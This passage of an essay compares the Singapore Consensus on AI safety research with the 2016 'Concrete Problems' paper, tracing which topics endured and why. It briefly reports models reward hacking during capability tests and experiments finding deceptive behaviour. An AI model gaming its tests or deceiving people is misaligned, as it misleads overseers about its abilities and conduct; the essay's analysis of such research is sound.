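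But the explicit objective has become less central. According to the Singapore Consensus, scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so most alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour. The document also covers problems well beyond the single agent and its designer, including management failures inside AI companies, groups of agents that interact badly, and a gradual loss of human influence in which no machine seizes control. It makes society's resilience to failures and misuse one of its four main areas. Much of this resembles concerns raised by Raji and Dobbe and by Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

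There are good reasons not to treat the overlap with 2016 as independent confirmation. Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities document, sit on the steering committee, and seven of the people listed give the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. The two documents both ask whether we are building the right system and whether we are building the system right, though engineers had used these questions for years. The organisers also asked for comments on a draft based partly on earlier lists of priorities, and people will accept topics in a draft that they would not have proposed themselves.

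Influence alone doesn't explain which topics lasted. If the contributors had copied the list out of habit, side effects and safe exploration should have kept their headings along with reward hacking. Contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University also had little reason to defend a list drawn up in California. The topics that grew were mostly those that had caused problems in real systems or in tests. METR, for example, encounters reward hacking when it is only trying to measure how capable a model is.

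Deception is harder to judge. Researchers designed experiments to look for it partly because Bostrom and others had predicted it, and without those predictions the experiments might have come later or not at all. But the predictions don't explain why the models behaved as they did.

The clearest legacy of "Concrete Problems" is its names for the problems. An engineer who had never read the paper would still have noticed a model exploiting flaws in its tests, but might have called that a bug. The concern itself is older. In its chapter on building trustworthy systems, the Singapore Consensus justifies the work by quoting Weld and Etzioni, rather than Bostrom or Amodei. They warned in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".
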